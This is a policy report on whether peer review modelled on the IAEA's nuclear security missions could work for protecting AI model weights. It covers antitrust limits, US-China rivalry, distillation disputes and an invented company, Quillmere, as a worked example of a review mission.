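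In her account of the summits, Holgate writes that people already understood how to improve nuclear security, but governments lacked the political will to take "hard and often expensive decisions". If she is right, another expert report would not have helped much unless it changed what a minister was willing to pay for. AI developers are in a somewhat different position, because nobody yet knows how to protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states. They may gain more from technical advice than a nuclear plant would, but they would face the same problem of will with any measure that is well understood but expensive.

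### Hosts that improved

Switzerland is one of the better documented cases of improvement after a mission. It had an IPPAS mission in 2018 and a follow-up in 2023 that covered all five modules. The second team saw significant progress on the first team's findings and noted that the country's security arrangements had become stronger, according to the European Nuclear Society's *Successfully Concluded Three IAEA Missions to Europe*.

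This result is favourable, but only the reviewers and their hosts have reported it, and the public summary does not say what changed. The cause is also harder to judge because Switzerland was already improving its security. Before the second visit, Bernard Stauffer of the Swiss nuclear regulator said that a mission complements a country's own view and reveals possible blind spots. He expected further advice "in those areas where we are still working on improvements" and planned to use it in an existing programme on radioactive sources. The reviewers may have improved or sped up this work, but it would probably have gone ahead without them.

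The mission could still have been worthwhile even if the host was already improving its security. An official who wants a bigger budget for computer security can show the finance ministry that foreign experts recommended it. An outside team may also notice problems that local staff no longer notice.

Belgium's case is harder to interpret. It hosted an IPPAS mission in 2014, the year of the Doel-4 sabotage, which shut the reactor down and caused about €30 million of damage, as NTI (2026) recounts. Belgium then tightened its security. The reviewers may have influenced how it did so, but after losing a reactor for months, the government hardly needed them to recognize the danger from insiders.

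### Incidents as a cause of change

Belgium seems to be fairly typical in this respect. Matthew Bunn and Eben Harrell of Harvard University surveyed nuclear security specialists in several countries for *Threat Perceptions and Drivers of Change in Nuclear Security Around the World* (2014). Respondents named incidents, above all the attacks of 11 September 2001, among the main reasons for stricter security. The survey measured opinion and may overstate the effect of incidents, because people remember a terrorist attack more easily than a committee's advice. But its results fit the history of nuclear safety, in which power companies accepted demanding inspections only after the Three Mile Island accident.

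Reviewers are supposed to find weaknesses before an incident exposes them. A break-in at Y-12, a site in Tennessee that stores much of the highly enriched uranium for American nuclear weapons, showed how difficult this is. Y-12 had a reputation as one of the most secure places in the country. In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and reached the outer wall of the building that holds the uranium. They painted slogans on the wall and hammered at it before a guard confronted them.

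The US Energy Department's inspector general found that the guards had responded badly to the alarms and that important security equipment was out of order. Staff had grown used to false alarms and broken cameras. The activists wanted publicity and had no means of getting inside, but they got much closer to the uranium than anyone had thought possible.

The break-in at Y-12 shows the risk of trusting a site's reputation, including one created by a favourable peer review. On paper, Y-12 had fences, sensors, cameras and an armed guard force. A visiting team that read the security plan and listened to a briefing could easily have been impressed. Reviewers might have realised that something was wrong if they had asked the guards how many false alarms they had on a normal night, or how long the broken cameras had been waiting for repair. An IPPAS team can ask such questions, but whether it does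 depends on its members and how much time they get with ordinary staff.

The security failure at Y-12 does not support the case for binding rules either, because it happened under mandatory oversight. The site was subject to compulsory federal rules, government inspections and mock attacks, and the inspector general concluded that federal overseers had missed the early signs of trouble. No IPPAS team had reviewed the site, so voluntary review was not tested there. Mandatory oversight made a difference afterwards, when the government could insist on changes and the company that supplied the guards lost its contract.

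### The Nuclear Security Index

The Nuclear Security Index, which NTI produces with Economist Enterprise, is the most systematic attempt to measure nuclear security around the world. It has three rankings. One compares how 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material protect it from theft, and another compares how all other countries support international efforts. The third compares how 48 countries and areas protect nuclear facilities from sabotage. NTI bases the scores on public information about laws, regulations, international commitments and conditions such as corruption and armed conflict.

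In the 2023 edition, the median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points, the first fall since the Index began. Eleven of these countries also did worse on international assurances, which concern how much reason a state gives others to trust its security. In the latest edition, published in September, NTI (2026) reported that most countries with such material or with nuclear facilities were making slow progress or none, but that 12 countries were still improving their own security and helping others.

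The 2026 edition also shows how many governments have not adopted some fairly basic requirements. NTI checked 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities.

| Measure | Countries and areas, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Staff must report suspicious behaviour | 26 |
| Sites must have a cybersecurity assessment every year | 12 |
| Site guards and outside responders hold joint exercises | 33 |
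| They hold these exercises every year | 21 |

No country has added a requirement for joint exercises since 2023, according to NTI. France, which hosted an IPPAS mission before 2016, has no such requirement. The IAEA has offered reviews of computer security since 2012, but fewer than a quarter of these governments require a yearly check. These low numbers count against the view that guidance and friendly advice spread good practice by themselves, although a site may do more than the law demands. A well-run plant, for example, would probably want its employees to report a suspicious colleague even without a rule.

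The NTI Index cannot show whether IPPAS works. NTI scores countries on what their governments require and promise, because it cannot observe how well the guards at a particular site perform. A country with excellent laws and guards who perform poorly would score well. NTI also gives countries credit for joining voluntary international initiatives, so states that cooperate more will tend to score higher even if the cooperation has no effect on their sites. This makes the total score a poor test of whether cooperation improves security.

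The United States, which has some of the strongest binding rules, had the largest fall in score that NTI has ever recorded between editions of the Index. It suspended some international cooperation, but its score fell mainly because its nuclear regulator, the NRC, had lost much of its independence. In April 2026 the NRC decided to phase out the mock attacks that Congress requires it to run at nuclear power plants, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026).

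The Union of Concerned Scientists is a long-standing critic of the nuclear industry, and power companies could continue testing their own guards. Even so, the decision weakens the common argument that binding rules last longer than voluntary commitments. Such rules probably do last longer, since the mock attacks continued for many years after leaders' interest in nuclear terrorism had faded, but a law needs an agency willing to carry it out. The IPPAS team that visited in 2024 could not have protected the regulator, because reviewers have no say over what a government does after they leave.

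### Too few missions and no certified reviewers

Anita Nilsson and colleagues made the most detailed criticism of IPPAS in a 2016 paper for a project of the Stanley Foundation, an American policy organisation now called the Stanley Center. Nilsson had previously run the IAEA's nuclear security office and wanted the service to grow. They call IPPAS broadly accepted and worth building on, but argue that it was too small, had no reliable way to choose its experts, and told the public almost nothing.

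The argument about size rests on a simple estimate that the IAEA would need to carry out about 20 missions a year. At least 56 countries had a nuclear programme, and reviewing each of them every five years would take about ten missions a year. Another 100 or so had powerful radioactive sources, for example in hospitals, and if a tenth of them asked for a mission each year, that would add ten more. The IAEA averaged 3.6 missions a year and carried out three in 2024.

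Even the first half of the estimate is about twice what the IAEA achieved in its best years. The details are debatable, since a country with a single radioactive source in a hospital hardly needs the same review as one with a plutonium plant.

To make 20 missions possible, Nilsson and colleagues proposed that IPPAS teams concentrate on national laws and regulators. Teams would visit a facility mainly as an example of how the rules worked in practice, and national authorities would check the other facilities. This is sensible because more than 700 facilities could be candidates for review, but it relies on the national regulator to judge what matters most to a thief, whether the guards at a given site would stop an intruder. If the regulator is weak, more missions of this kind would produce more advice about its rules but reveal little about security at the sites it oversees.

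Their second complaint was that the IAEA had no clear criteria for who was qualified to be a reviewer and did not require reviewers to be certified. They wanted an internationally accepted certification scheme, which national training centres could run, and a shared process for security clearances. Certification would make it easier for a host to trust reviewers it did not know. But it would take time and money, and the paper warns that there were far too few qualified people for a larger programme. A strict certification requirement introduced too early could have made that shortage worse.

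Secrecy is the most serious complaint for anyone trying to judge whether the reviews work. Nilsson and colleagues concluded that, apart from the findings a few governments had published, the system gave outsiders no substantive information about the state of a country's nuclear security. Governments have not been much more open outside the reviews. Holgate notes that in the 2023 Index, only 24 of 47 countries with significant nuclear facilities had publicly reported on their progress in the previous two years.

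### Finding out whether missions work

Serious thefts are too rare for a count of them to measure success. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a group of countries would normally suffer two serious thefts in ten years, and that it has only one in the ten years after IPPAS missions. If thefts happen independently of one another, there is about a 41 per cent chance of having one or none in that decade even if the missions did nothing, so the fall would not show that the missions had halved the risk.

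A researcher could instead ask whether countries adopt better security requirements after a mission. The Index already tracks many of these requirements, and the names of host countries are generally public. But it is hard to find a fair comparison group, because countries that never invite reviewers probably differ from hosts in many ways, including how much their governments care about security.

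Countries still waiting for a mission they requested would make a fairer comparison, since they have volunteered too. There were just 11 of them in late 2016, and new laws often take longer to pass than a mission takes to arrange, so a study using them could detect only a large and rapid effect. It would still be more informative than a count of missions.

The IAEA could use the mission and follow-up reports it already holds to publish the share of recommendations that hosts have carried out and the kinds they most often leave undone, without naming any country. If hosts had fixed staff vetting but put off expensive work on barriers, for example, that would suggest that they mainly follow advice that is cheap to carry out.

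## Whether competitors and rival states can act as peers

A Swiss expert on guard forces who reviews an American research reactor does not work for a competitor, and both governments want to keep uranium away from terrorists, so the expert has good reason to give honest advice. AI developers would find it harder to assemble a team of such reviewers. The people who best understand how to protect model weights mostly work for direct competitors, and an international team might include someone from a state that the host suspects of trying to steal the weights.

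Commercial rivalry and rivalry between states cause different problems. American developers compete with each other but fear the same spies. An American and a Chinese specialist might not compete commercially, yet work for governments that spy on each other.

### Reviewers from a competitor

Suppose OpenAI invited an engineer from Google to examine how it guards its weights. The engineer would need to know who can access the weights, which servers hold them and how the company moves them between data centres. From these details, a good engineer could probably work out roughly how large the model is and how many chips OpenAI uses to run it. The engineer might keep every promise of confidentiality and still make better guesses about OpenAI's plans once back at Google.

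American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, so OpenAI would want a written agreement before the visit. Even with one, OpenAI would struggle to prove copying if Google later launched something similar. Developers already accuse one another of taking secrets. In 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI employees to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI denied the allegation.

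A Google engineer reviewing OpenAI's security would meet specialists whom other developers would like to hire. OpenAI might ask Google not to recruit them, but such a promise can break competition law. In 2010 the US Justice Department required Google, Apple and four other technology companies to end agreements not to approach each other's employees. A promise that covered only the people the engineer met, and lasted about a year, would be easier to defend, since few hosts would agree to a review without it.

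### What competition law allows

Competition (antitrust) law stops rivals from fixing prices, dividing up customers or jointly holding back products. Felstead (2025) examines three possible concerns about cooperation between AI developers, which are restrictions on output, division of markets and exchange of information. A security review mainly involves the third. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce US competition law, said that antitrust should not impede legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. A developer that told a rival how it checks job applicants would therefore probably face little risk of action by either agency.

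Company lawyers are still cautious, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (August 2026). Whether cooperation is legal depends on the facts of each case, so an engineer who finds a flaw may need a lawyer's approval before calling a counterpart at another company. Antitrust authorities can assess a plan in advance, but this often takes months. In late 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, urged them to include clear protection for work on AI safety and security.

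The Just Security article comes from people who helped develop a bill on the subject and so have an interest in presenting the problem as serious. Companies may also blame the law when they don't want to help a competitor, and the article acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries play a part. But it also quotes the head of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' joint body, who told Congress that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it "given existing antitrust concerns".

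### A law on short extensions

American companies have firmer protection when they warn each other about cyberattacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets them share signs of an attack, such as the network addresses an intruder uses, without antitrust liability. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains that the Act also covers defensive measures and exempts shared information from freedom of information requests.

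The Act first expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for short periods. The current extension runs until 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want it to last until 2035. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, will not accept a long renewal unless it also stops the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. AI developers could therefore lose their legal protection because of an unrelated dispute.

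Specialists disagree about how much the interruptions have mattered. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs said that some organisations stopped sharing entirely when the Act lapsed in 2025 (Alger, 2026, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*). Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change, although the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers. Both may be right, because companies that have shared warnings for years will probably continue. Those that have never done so can easily put off starting, and many AI developers are closer to this second group.

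The Act seems to fit the theft of weights fairly well, because breaking into a server to copy a file is an ordinary cyberattack. It also protects companies that help each other against cyber threats, so it might cover much of a review of computer security, but less clearly advice on guards, buildings or staff vetting. Distillation is also uncertain, since the company doing it may use the same access as any customer. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but he would like Congress to add distillation.

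### A bill for AI security

In July 2026 a Democratic and a Republican senator proposed a more specific law. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026) would allow companies to exchange "information or assistance" about certain AI security risks without breaking antitrust law. The bill counts staff as a form of assistance and lists copying model weights as a form of unauthorised access. It would therefore seem to cover a developer that lent a specialist to check a rival's defences against Chinese spies.

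The protection has several conditions:

- The companies must prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of what they did had another purpose.
- A company that receives information or help must use it for security and have internal controls that limit other uses.
- They may not fix prices, organise a boycott, or exchange information about prices or costs.

The last condition would affect how reviewers write their reports. They could say that a data centre needs more guards, but might not be able to include a table of what the developer pays for its servers. The bill deals only with antitrust law, so a host could still sue over stolen trade secrets.

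The bill's other main provision, which is more controversial, would let companies agree to delay training or releasing AI models if they notified the Justice Department first. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and for letting rivals coordinate the slowdown. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). The following month, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration objected to a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

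Senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked competition experts how the law should treat rivals that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

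Nearly all of this opposition is to slowing development, which a security review does not require. Congress could pass the part on information and assistance by itself, and that part would probably be easier to defend.

Ferguson also warned that the regulations AI companies were asking for would shield them from new competitors, and a similar concern applies to peer review. If customers began to expect a good review before buying an AI service, a club of large developers could hurt smaller competitors by refusing to review them. The Frontier Model Forum has no start-up members. Smaller developers already worry about a US framework for testing new models, after officials briefed only a handful of companies on it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A review group would need to publish its conditions for joining, and might have to accept companies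 its founders would rather keep out.

### American, Russian and British exchanges

The United States and Russia never fully trusted each other with nuclear secrets, but they exchanged security practices. After the Soviet Union collapsed, both feared that someone might steal its uranium, plutonium or weapons. Holgate, who worked on the American programmes, gives part of the credit for preventing such thefts to the people in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus who suddenly became responsible for the material.

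Yearly workshops on good practice grew out of a joint statement that Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin made in 2005. Britain joined in 2008. The seventh workshop was a two-day meeting in Vienna in 2013, according to the NNSA. Senior security officials from the NNSA, the Russian state nuclear company Rosatom and the British defence ministry led it. Each country described how it protects nuclear material, and the participants then discussed ways to prevent theft or seizure.

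This was an impressive group to bring together, because all three countries have nuclear weapons and two of them had spent decades preparing for war with each other. But the format required little disclosure. A speaker could describe a good way to train guards without revealing the design basis threat or how many guards a site has. In the wider American programme to improve security in Russia, US specialists visited many sites, but Russia kept them out of the plants where it assembles and dismantles warheads.

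The cooperation broke down after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The United States suspended some nuclear work with Russia, and that December Russian officials told their American counterparts that they would end most joint work on protecting Russian material, the Boston Globe reported the next month. Nuclear theft was no less dangerous than before, but this shared threat was not enough to keep the two governments working together during a serious political dispute.

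Russia could keep whatever its specialists had learned from the workshops. Losing American help would have caused more trouble if Russia had depended on American experts to run its alarms. Similarly, AI developers could cope with losing a yearly meeting with specialists from a rival country, but they should not rely on that country for urgent warnings.

### The Beijing centre and a mission to Lebanon

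Suspicion of theft has ended nuclear security cooperation before. In the 1990s, American and Chinese weapons laboratories began an exchange on protecting nuclear material. It stopped at the end of the decade, after a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs. AI developers are in a similar position, since they too may suspect their partners of theft.

China and the United States later found a safer way to work together. In 2011 they agreed to set up a nuclear security centre in Beijing, which opened in March 2016. China built it, and the United States contributed equipment and expertise. The centre trains people who protect nuclear material and tests security equipment. A training centre suits rivals because an instructor can demonstrate an alarm without showing where any real site has installed one.

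Specialists from rival states can also work together on a third country's security. A Moroccan specialist led an IPPAS mission to Lebanon with experts from Albania, the Czech Republic, Russia and the IAEA, according to *IAEA concludes nuclear security advisory mission in Lebanon*. Albania and the Czech Republic belong to NATO, the alliance formed to counter the Soviet Union, but their experts still had to agree with the Russian expert on the advice. The team visited a storage facility for radioactive sources, medical facilities and an industrial company, and also reviewed transport and computer security.

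The Lebanese mission was much less sensitive than a review of an American or Russian weapons site would have been, and none of the experts had to expose their own country's defences. When the United States hosted its 2024 mission, which included a weapons laboratory, the team had no Russian or Chinese member. So there is decent evidence that rivals can review a third country together, but much less evidence that they would let each other into their most important sites.

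Holgate recalls that the countries at the Nuclear Security Summits were "far from like-minded", but their leaders accepted that no country could stop nuclear terrorism alone. Since then, the divide between richer and poorer countries has widened again. She warns that nuclear security will remain stuck in bloc politics as long as nonaligned states see it as a favour to the West. Many governments might see protecting AI models as a similar favour, since a stolen American model is first of all a loss to an American company.

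### What rival states might work on

The most detailed study of which AI work rivals could share is by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. It considers four risks:

- Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It might help the rival more than it helps one's own side.
- It might reveal sensitive information.
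- It might give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a weakness in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of research against these risks. They judge that written protocols and verification methods would be easier to work on together than shared infrastructure or tests of AI models. Protocols are easier because they mostly record what both sides already know. The researchers support these judgements with arguments and historical examples, not results from trying such cooperation.

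One suggestion is that specialists from several countries develop joint standards for securing model weights, while each developer keeps its own security measures secret. They might study encryption methods for very large files, or specify how AI systems should connect to the tamper-resistant devices that guard encryption keys. Countries already write cryptographic standards together and build their own secure systems from them. Such standards meet the usual test for what developers can share, because knowing a good public standard should not be enough to defeat it.

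Rivals have gone further than this when one of them saw a benefit. In the early 1960s, according to the study, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and Americans would be safer if nobody could set off a Soviet bomb without permission.

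The benefit to the United States of better protection for Chinese model weights is less obvious. Better security would help if terrorists might otherwise steal a dangerous model, but it would also make it harder for American intelligence services to learn what Chinese developers were doing. Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their best models, so a standard for guarding those weights would be of little use to them.

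The study also suggests ways for an outsider to confirm that a developer's security is adequate without seeing its weights. This would be verification, as in nuclear safeguards, rather than peer review, and it would be more useful to a suspicious rival but riskier for the host. Inspectors in a data centre might notice which security systems it uses, and a state that helped design the method might build in a hidden way to cheat. The study proposes developing such methods in public and paying people who find flaws, which would reduce the risk of cheating but not the risk of inspectors learning about the host's security.

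### Distillation and the US-Chinese talks

Current relations between the United States and China make even modest cooperation difficult. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Just Security noted that a White House official has also said Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3.

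Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers use it widely, and it is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. A joint standard for securing model weights would not prevent distillation, which does not require access to them.

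The accusation still matters for peer review because it names some of the Chinese developers that would be the obvious peers. American companies believe distillation is reducing their lead, and the head of the Frontier Model Forum told Congress that it had helped shrink the lead of US models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Companies that believe this are unlikely to show Chinese competitors how they protect their models.

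The United States and China are at least talking about AI. Bucknall and colleagues recount that the two governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that their leaders agreed that November that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the United States announced a new AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

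Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should remain under human control. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

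These talks fall far short of a joint review of anyone's servers, but the incident channel could be useful for security. If criminals stole a dangerous model in one country and ran it on computers in the other, a quick warning might help both governments, and neither would have to explain how its developers guard their weights.

### Which peers are plausible

Companies in the same country are the most plausible peers. The same courts can enforce their confidentiality agreements, and the same security agencies can warn them about spies. Their main difficulties are commercial and legal, which contracts and clearer law could reduce. They could start with subjects that reveal little about their models, such as how quickly they remove former employees' access.

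Specialists from allied governments might in some ways make better reviewers than competitors, because they do not sell AI models. The United States accepted experts from Britain, Canada, Japan and other friendly countries for its 2024 nuclear mission, and American and British government institutes have tested AI models together. But a friendly government may still be a security risk. The New York Times investigation into spying on American technology companies named Persian Gulf states, several of which are US partners, as a source of the threat. Cooperation between companies would also have to comply with each country's competition law, and an American exemption would not protect them in Europe. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported in September that a senior American official wanted to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before judging them.

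Rival states could write general standards, warn each other about incidents and perhaps train specialists from third countries together. They seem unlikely to review each other's leading developers while each suspects the other of trying to steal the weights. That might change if both came to fear a terrorist group with a stolen model more than each other, but the American experience with Russia suggests that even then a political crisis could end the arrangement.

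## What each mechanism would look like at an AI developer

Companies in the same country are the most plausible peers, so AI developers in the United States could try the nuclear security mechanisms among themselves first. They could start surveying their own staff or writing guidance almost immediately. A review mission would take longer to arrange, because nobody in the AI industry does the IAEA's job of picking reviewers and keeping their findings confidential.

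### A review mission to an invented company

Quillmere and its peer review mission are invented for illustration, and no one has proposed this scheme. The company has 1,500 employees and trains its models in two rented data centres. Its managers believe it has reached SL3, which means it could stop a cybercrime gang or a disloyal employee, and they want to know whether they are right.

The chief executive requests the peer review mission with the board's approval. The head of security could request it alone, but might lack the authority to act on expensive advice. At OpenAI, staff took security concerns to top leaders and the board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). A chief executive who asked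 for the advice may find it a little harder to ignore.

The **convener**, which organises the mission, is an independent non-profit with a small staff. The Frontier Model Forum could also do this, since it already runs a private channel for threat intelligence, as Meserole (2026) told Congress, but the companies under review fund it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is another option. By May 2026 every major American developer had agreed to let CAISI evaluate its models before release, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). CAISI therefore knows all the likely hosts. However, its experience is in testing models, and engineers might be less frank with a government body.

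**The team.** The convener proposes eight people:

- a leader who has retired from running security at a bank
- three security engineers from other AI developers
- two data centre specialists who do not work for Quillmere's suppliers
- a specialist in insider threats from a nuclear operator
- a member of the convener's staff

The convener checks reviewers' identities, finances and conflicts of interest. It prefers people whom a government has already cleared, because private vetting may be too weak to catch a state's agent. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether companies can vet people well enough for SL5 without government help. Quillmere can turn down any reviewer, as an IPPAS host can, but the report will record how many it rejected.

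**The modules.** The mission covers five subjects.

| Module | What the team reviews | What Quillmere withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who can delay a release on security grounds, and how often they have done so | Future release dates |
| Insiders | Vetting rules, and how fast leavers lose their access | Names of staff under suspicion |
| Weight storage and access | Where copies exist, and how many people can read them | The weights, their size and the encryption keys |
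| Computing suppliers | Who can enter the data centres, and the security terms in contracts | Prices and numbers of chips |
| Incident response | Past incidents, and a rehearsal of a theft | Open investigations |

The three engineers from competitors review governance, insider threats and incident response. The other five team members review storage and suppliers, the areas where a rival could learn the most about Quillmere's models.

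The convener can look for gaps in this list by comparing it with RAND's catalogue of attacks, which Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces in nine categories. The modules cover most of them, including bribery, stolen login details and extra copies of the weights in less secure places. They omit distillation, which does not require access to the stored weights. The catalogue also includes a military takeover, which Quillmere can do little about.

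In the first week of the visit, the team reads documents and interviews staff. An employee with a good search tool can learn a lot without breaking into anything, so a useful exercise is to ask a recent recruit to find out as much as possible about the company's secrets using its own AI assistant. In October 2026, US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. The charges are unproven.

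In the second week, the five reviewers whose employers don't compete with the company visit a data centre in pairs, with an escort. The SL5 draft similarly requires a continuous escort in its most sensitive areas for anyone without the highest internal clearance, and requires the company to log everything the visitor does.

These five can try to calculate whether the defenders would respond in time, which IPPAS teams usually lack the figures to do. The SL5 draft calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, but about nine days over one of 10 megabits per second. If Quillmere's staff need six hours to notice and stop a suspicious transfer, they could stop it well before it finished on the slower connection, but not on the faster one.

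Quillmere can disclose how long a theft would take without disclosing the size of the model. To test the response, an employee copies a dummy file of random numbers while the reviewers time how long it takes someone to notice. The report records only whether the staff stopped the transfer in time, since the exact figures would help a thief. The test somewhat overstates how well Quillmere would do against a real thief, who might compress the file or send it out by several routes at once.

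The reviewers write their notes and report on laptops that belong to Quillmere and never leave the building. Unlike the IAEA, the convener keeps no copy of the report, so none can be stolen from it. It records only the number of recommendations under each module. This limits what the convener learns about common mistakes, so once Quillmere has fixed a problem, the convener asks it to approve a short account of any general lesson.

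The full report goes to the chief executive, the head of security and a committee of independent board members. The companies that signed the White House Accord are already aiming for such a committee, as Stan reported, so the larger developers may soon have one. The reviewers' employers don't receive any part of the report. The public gets one page with the dates, the modules, the number of recommendations and, later, the share of them that Quillmere has carried out.

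A government might also want the chapter on insiders. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers send evidence about their insider defences mainly to regulators in confidence, because a malicious employee could exploit a detailed public account. Quillmere may choose to share the chapter this way, but if it were required to, its staff might tell the reviewers less.

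The review team tells Quillmere's head of security about urgent findings, such as an unguarded copy of the weights, on the day it discovers them. The team delivers its report two weeks after the visit. Three of the original reviewers return after three months and spend two days checking what Quillmere has fixed. The next full mission takes place a year after the first.

This example keeps most of the IPPAS procedure, including the invitation, the host's veto and the private report. The main changes are a much faster timetable and a team divided between competitors and outsiders. The example also lacks the national regulator that an IPPAS host usually has, so if Quillmere decides that isolating its servers would cost too much, the reviewers can only recommend it again next year.

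### The arithmetic of yearly reviews

A two-week review by eight people takes 16 person-weeks, so reviewing ten developers a year would take 160. At about 46 working weeks a year, that equals three and a half full-time posts, excluding preparation. IPPAS reviewers spend about three weeks in total on a two-week mission. At that rate, the ten reviews would take 240 person-weeks, or a little over five posts.

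Money would hardly be an obstacle. Even if each specialist cost $1 million a year, a hypothetical and fairly generous figure, the reviewers' time for all ten developers would cost about $5 million, a small fraction of the cost of training one leading model.

The hosts could easily spend more time than the reviewers. About 70 people at Sandia spent roughly a year preparing for the 2024 IPPAS mission. If each spent 5 per cent of their time on it (also an invented figure), the preparation took three and a half person-years, as much as all ten AI teams together would spend on visits. A yearly scheme would need to rely on hosts' existing documents and discourage them from making slides.

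Finding the reviewers would be harder than paying them. Ten missions have 80 places for reviewers, and developers would fill only 30 of them if each lent three engineers a year. The convener would need to fill the other 50 with qualified people who don't work for a competitor, and would probably have to use some of them several times. Those people would become very good reviewers, but also more attractive targets for a foreign intelligence service.

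Yearly missions are already much more frequent than nuclear ones, for which Nilsson and colleagues recommended a cycle of four to six years. On a four-year cycle, a developer that hosted a mission when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022 would only now be due for its second. Large developers release new models several times a year, and their defences can change almost as fast. In August 2026, according to one of AsiaOne's sources, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to its security infrastructure, which would have made a review from July out of date within months.

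Even a year between reviews may be too long, so developers could follow one full mission with short visits. Suppose that four reviewers visit for three days every three months. This takes 48 person-days a year per developer, compared with 80 for a full mission, so reviewing ten developers would take about two full-time posts. Each visit covers one module and any unfinished recommendations, so the team covers all five modules in 15 months. A visit could also come early if the developer opens a new data centre or has a break-in.

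A three-day visit leaves little time for interviews, and an engineer may not admit a mistake to someone they met that morning. Sending the same reviewers each time would help, but after two years they might be too friendly with the host to press an awkward question. The convener could replace one of the four reviewers at every visit, so that nobody stays longer than a year.

### A yardstick for reviewers

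Reviewers of AI developers have no agreed text like those IPPAS teams cite in their recommendations, but RAND's benchmarks are a reasonable substitute. Quillmere says it has reached SL3, so the team recommends a change wherever the company lacks a measure that RAND lists for that level, such as software that makes it hard for authorised staff to copy the weights. Anything else the reviewers propose is a suggestion. RAND wrote its list in 2024, and no group of governments or developers has formally adopted it, so Quillmere can dispute a measure more easily than a state can dispute INFCIRC/225.

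The SL5 Task Force is writing something more detailed. It started work in March 2025 and published its first draft a year later, while the current revision of INFCIRC/225 will take ten years. The task force has about 100 people on its technical side. In the draft, it thanks the head of security at OpenAI and the deputy head of security at Anthropic for their contributions, but notes that this does not imply their endorsement.

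The draft has requirements in five areas:

- **Networks:** the systems used to develop the most sensitive models have no connection to outside networks, and the weights sit in an even more isolated part.
- **Buildings:** sensitive areas follow US rules for rooms that hold highly classified material, with shielding against stray radio signals.
- **Machines:** AI chips can protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around them.
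- **Personnel:** staff fall into five levels of sensitivity, and two people must approve critical operations on the weights.
- **Suppliers:** the developer inspects components for tampering and screens outside data for hidden attacks.

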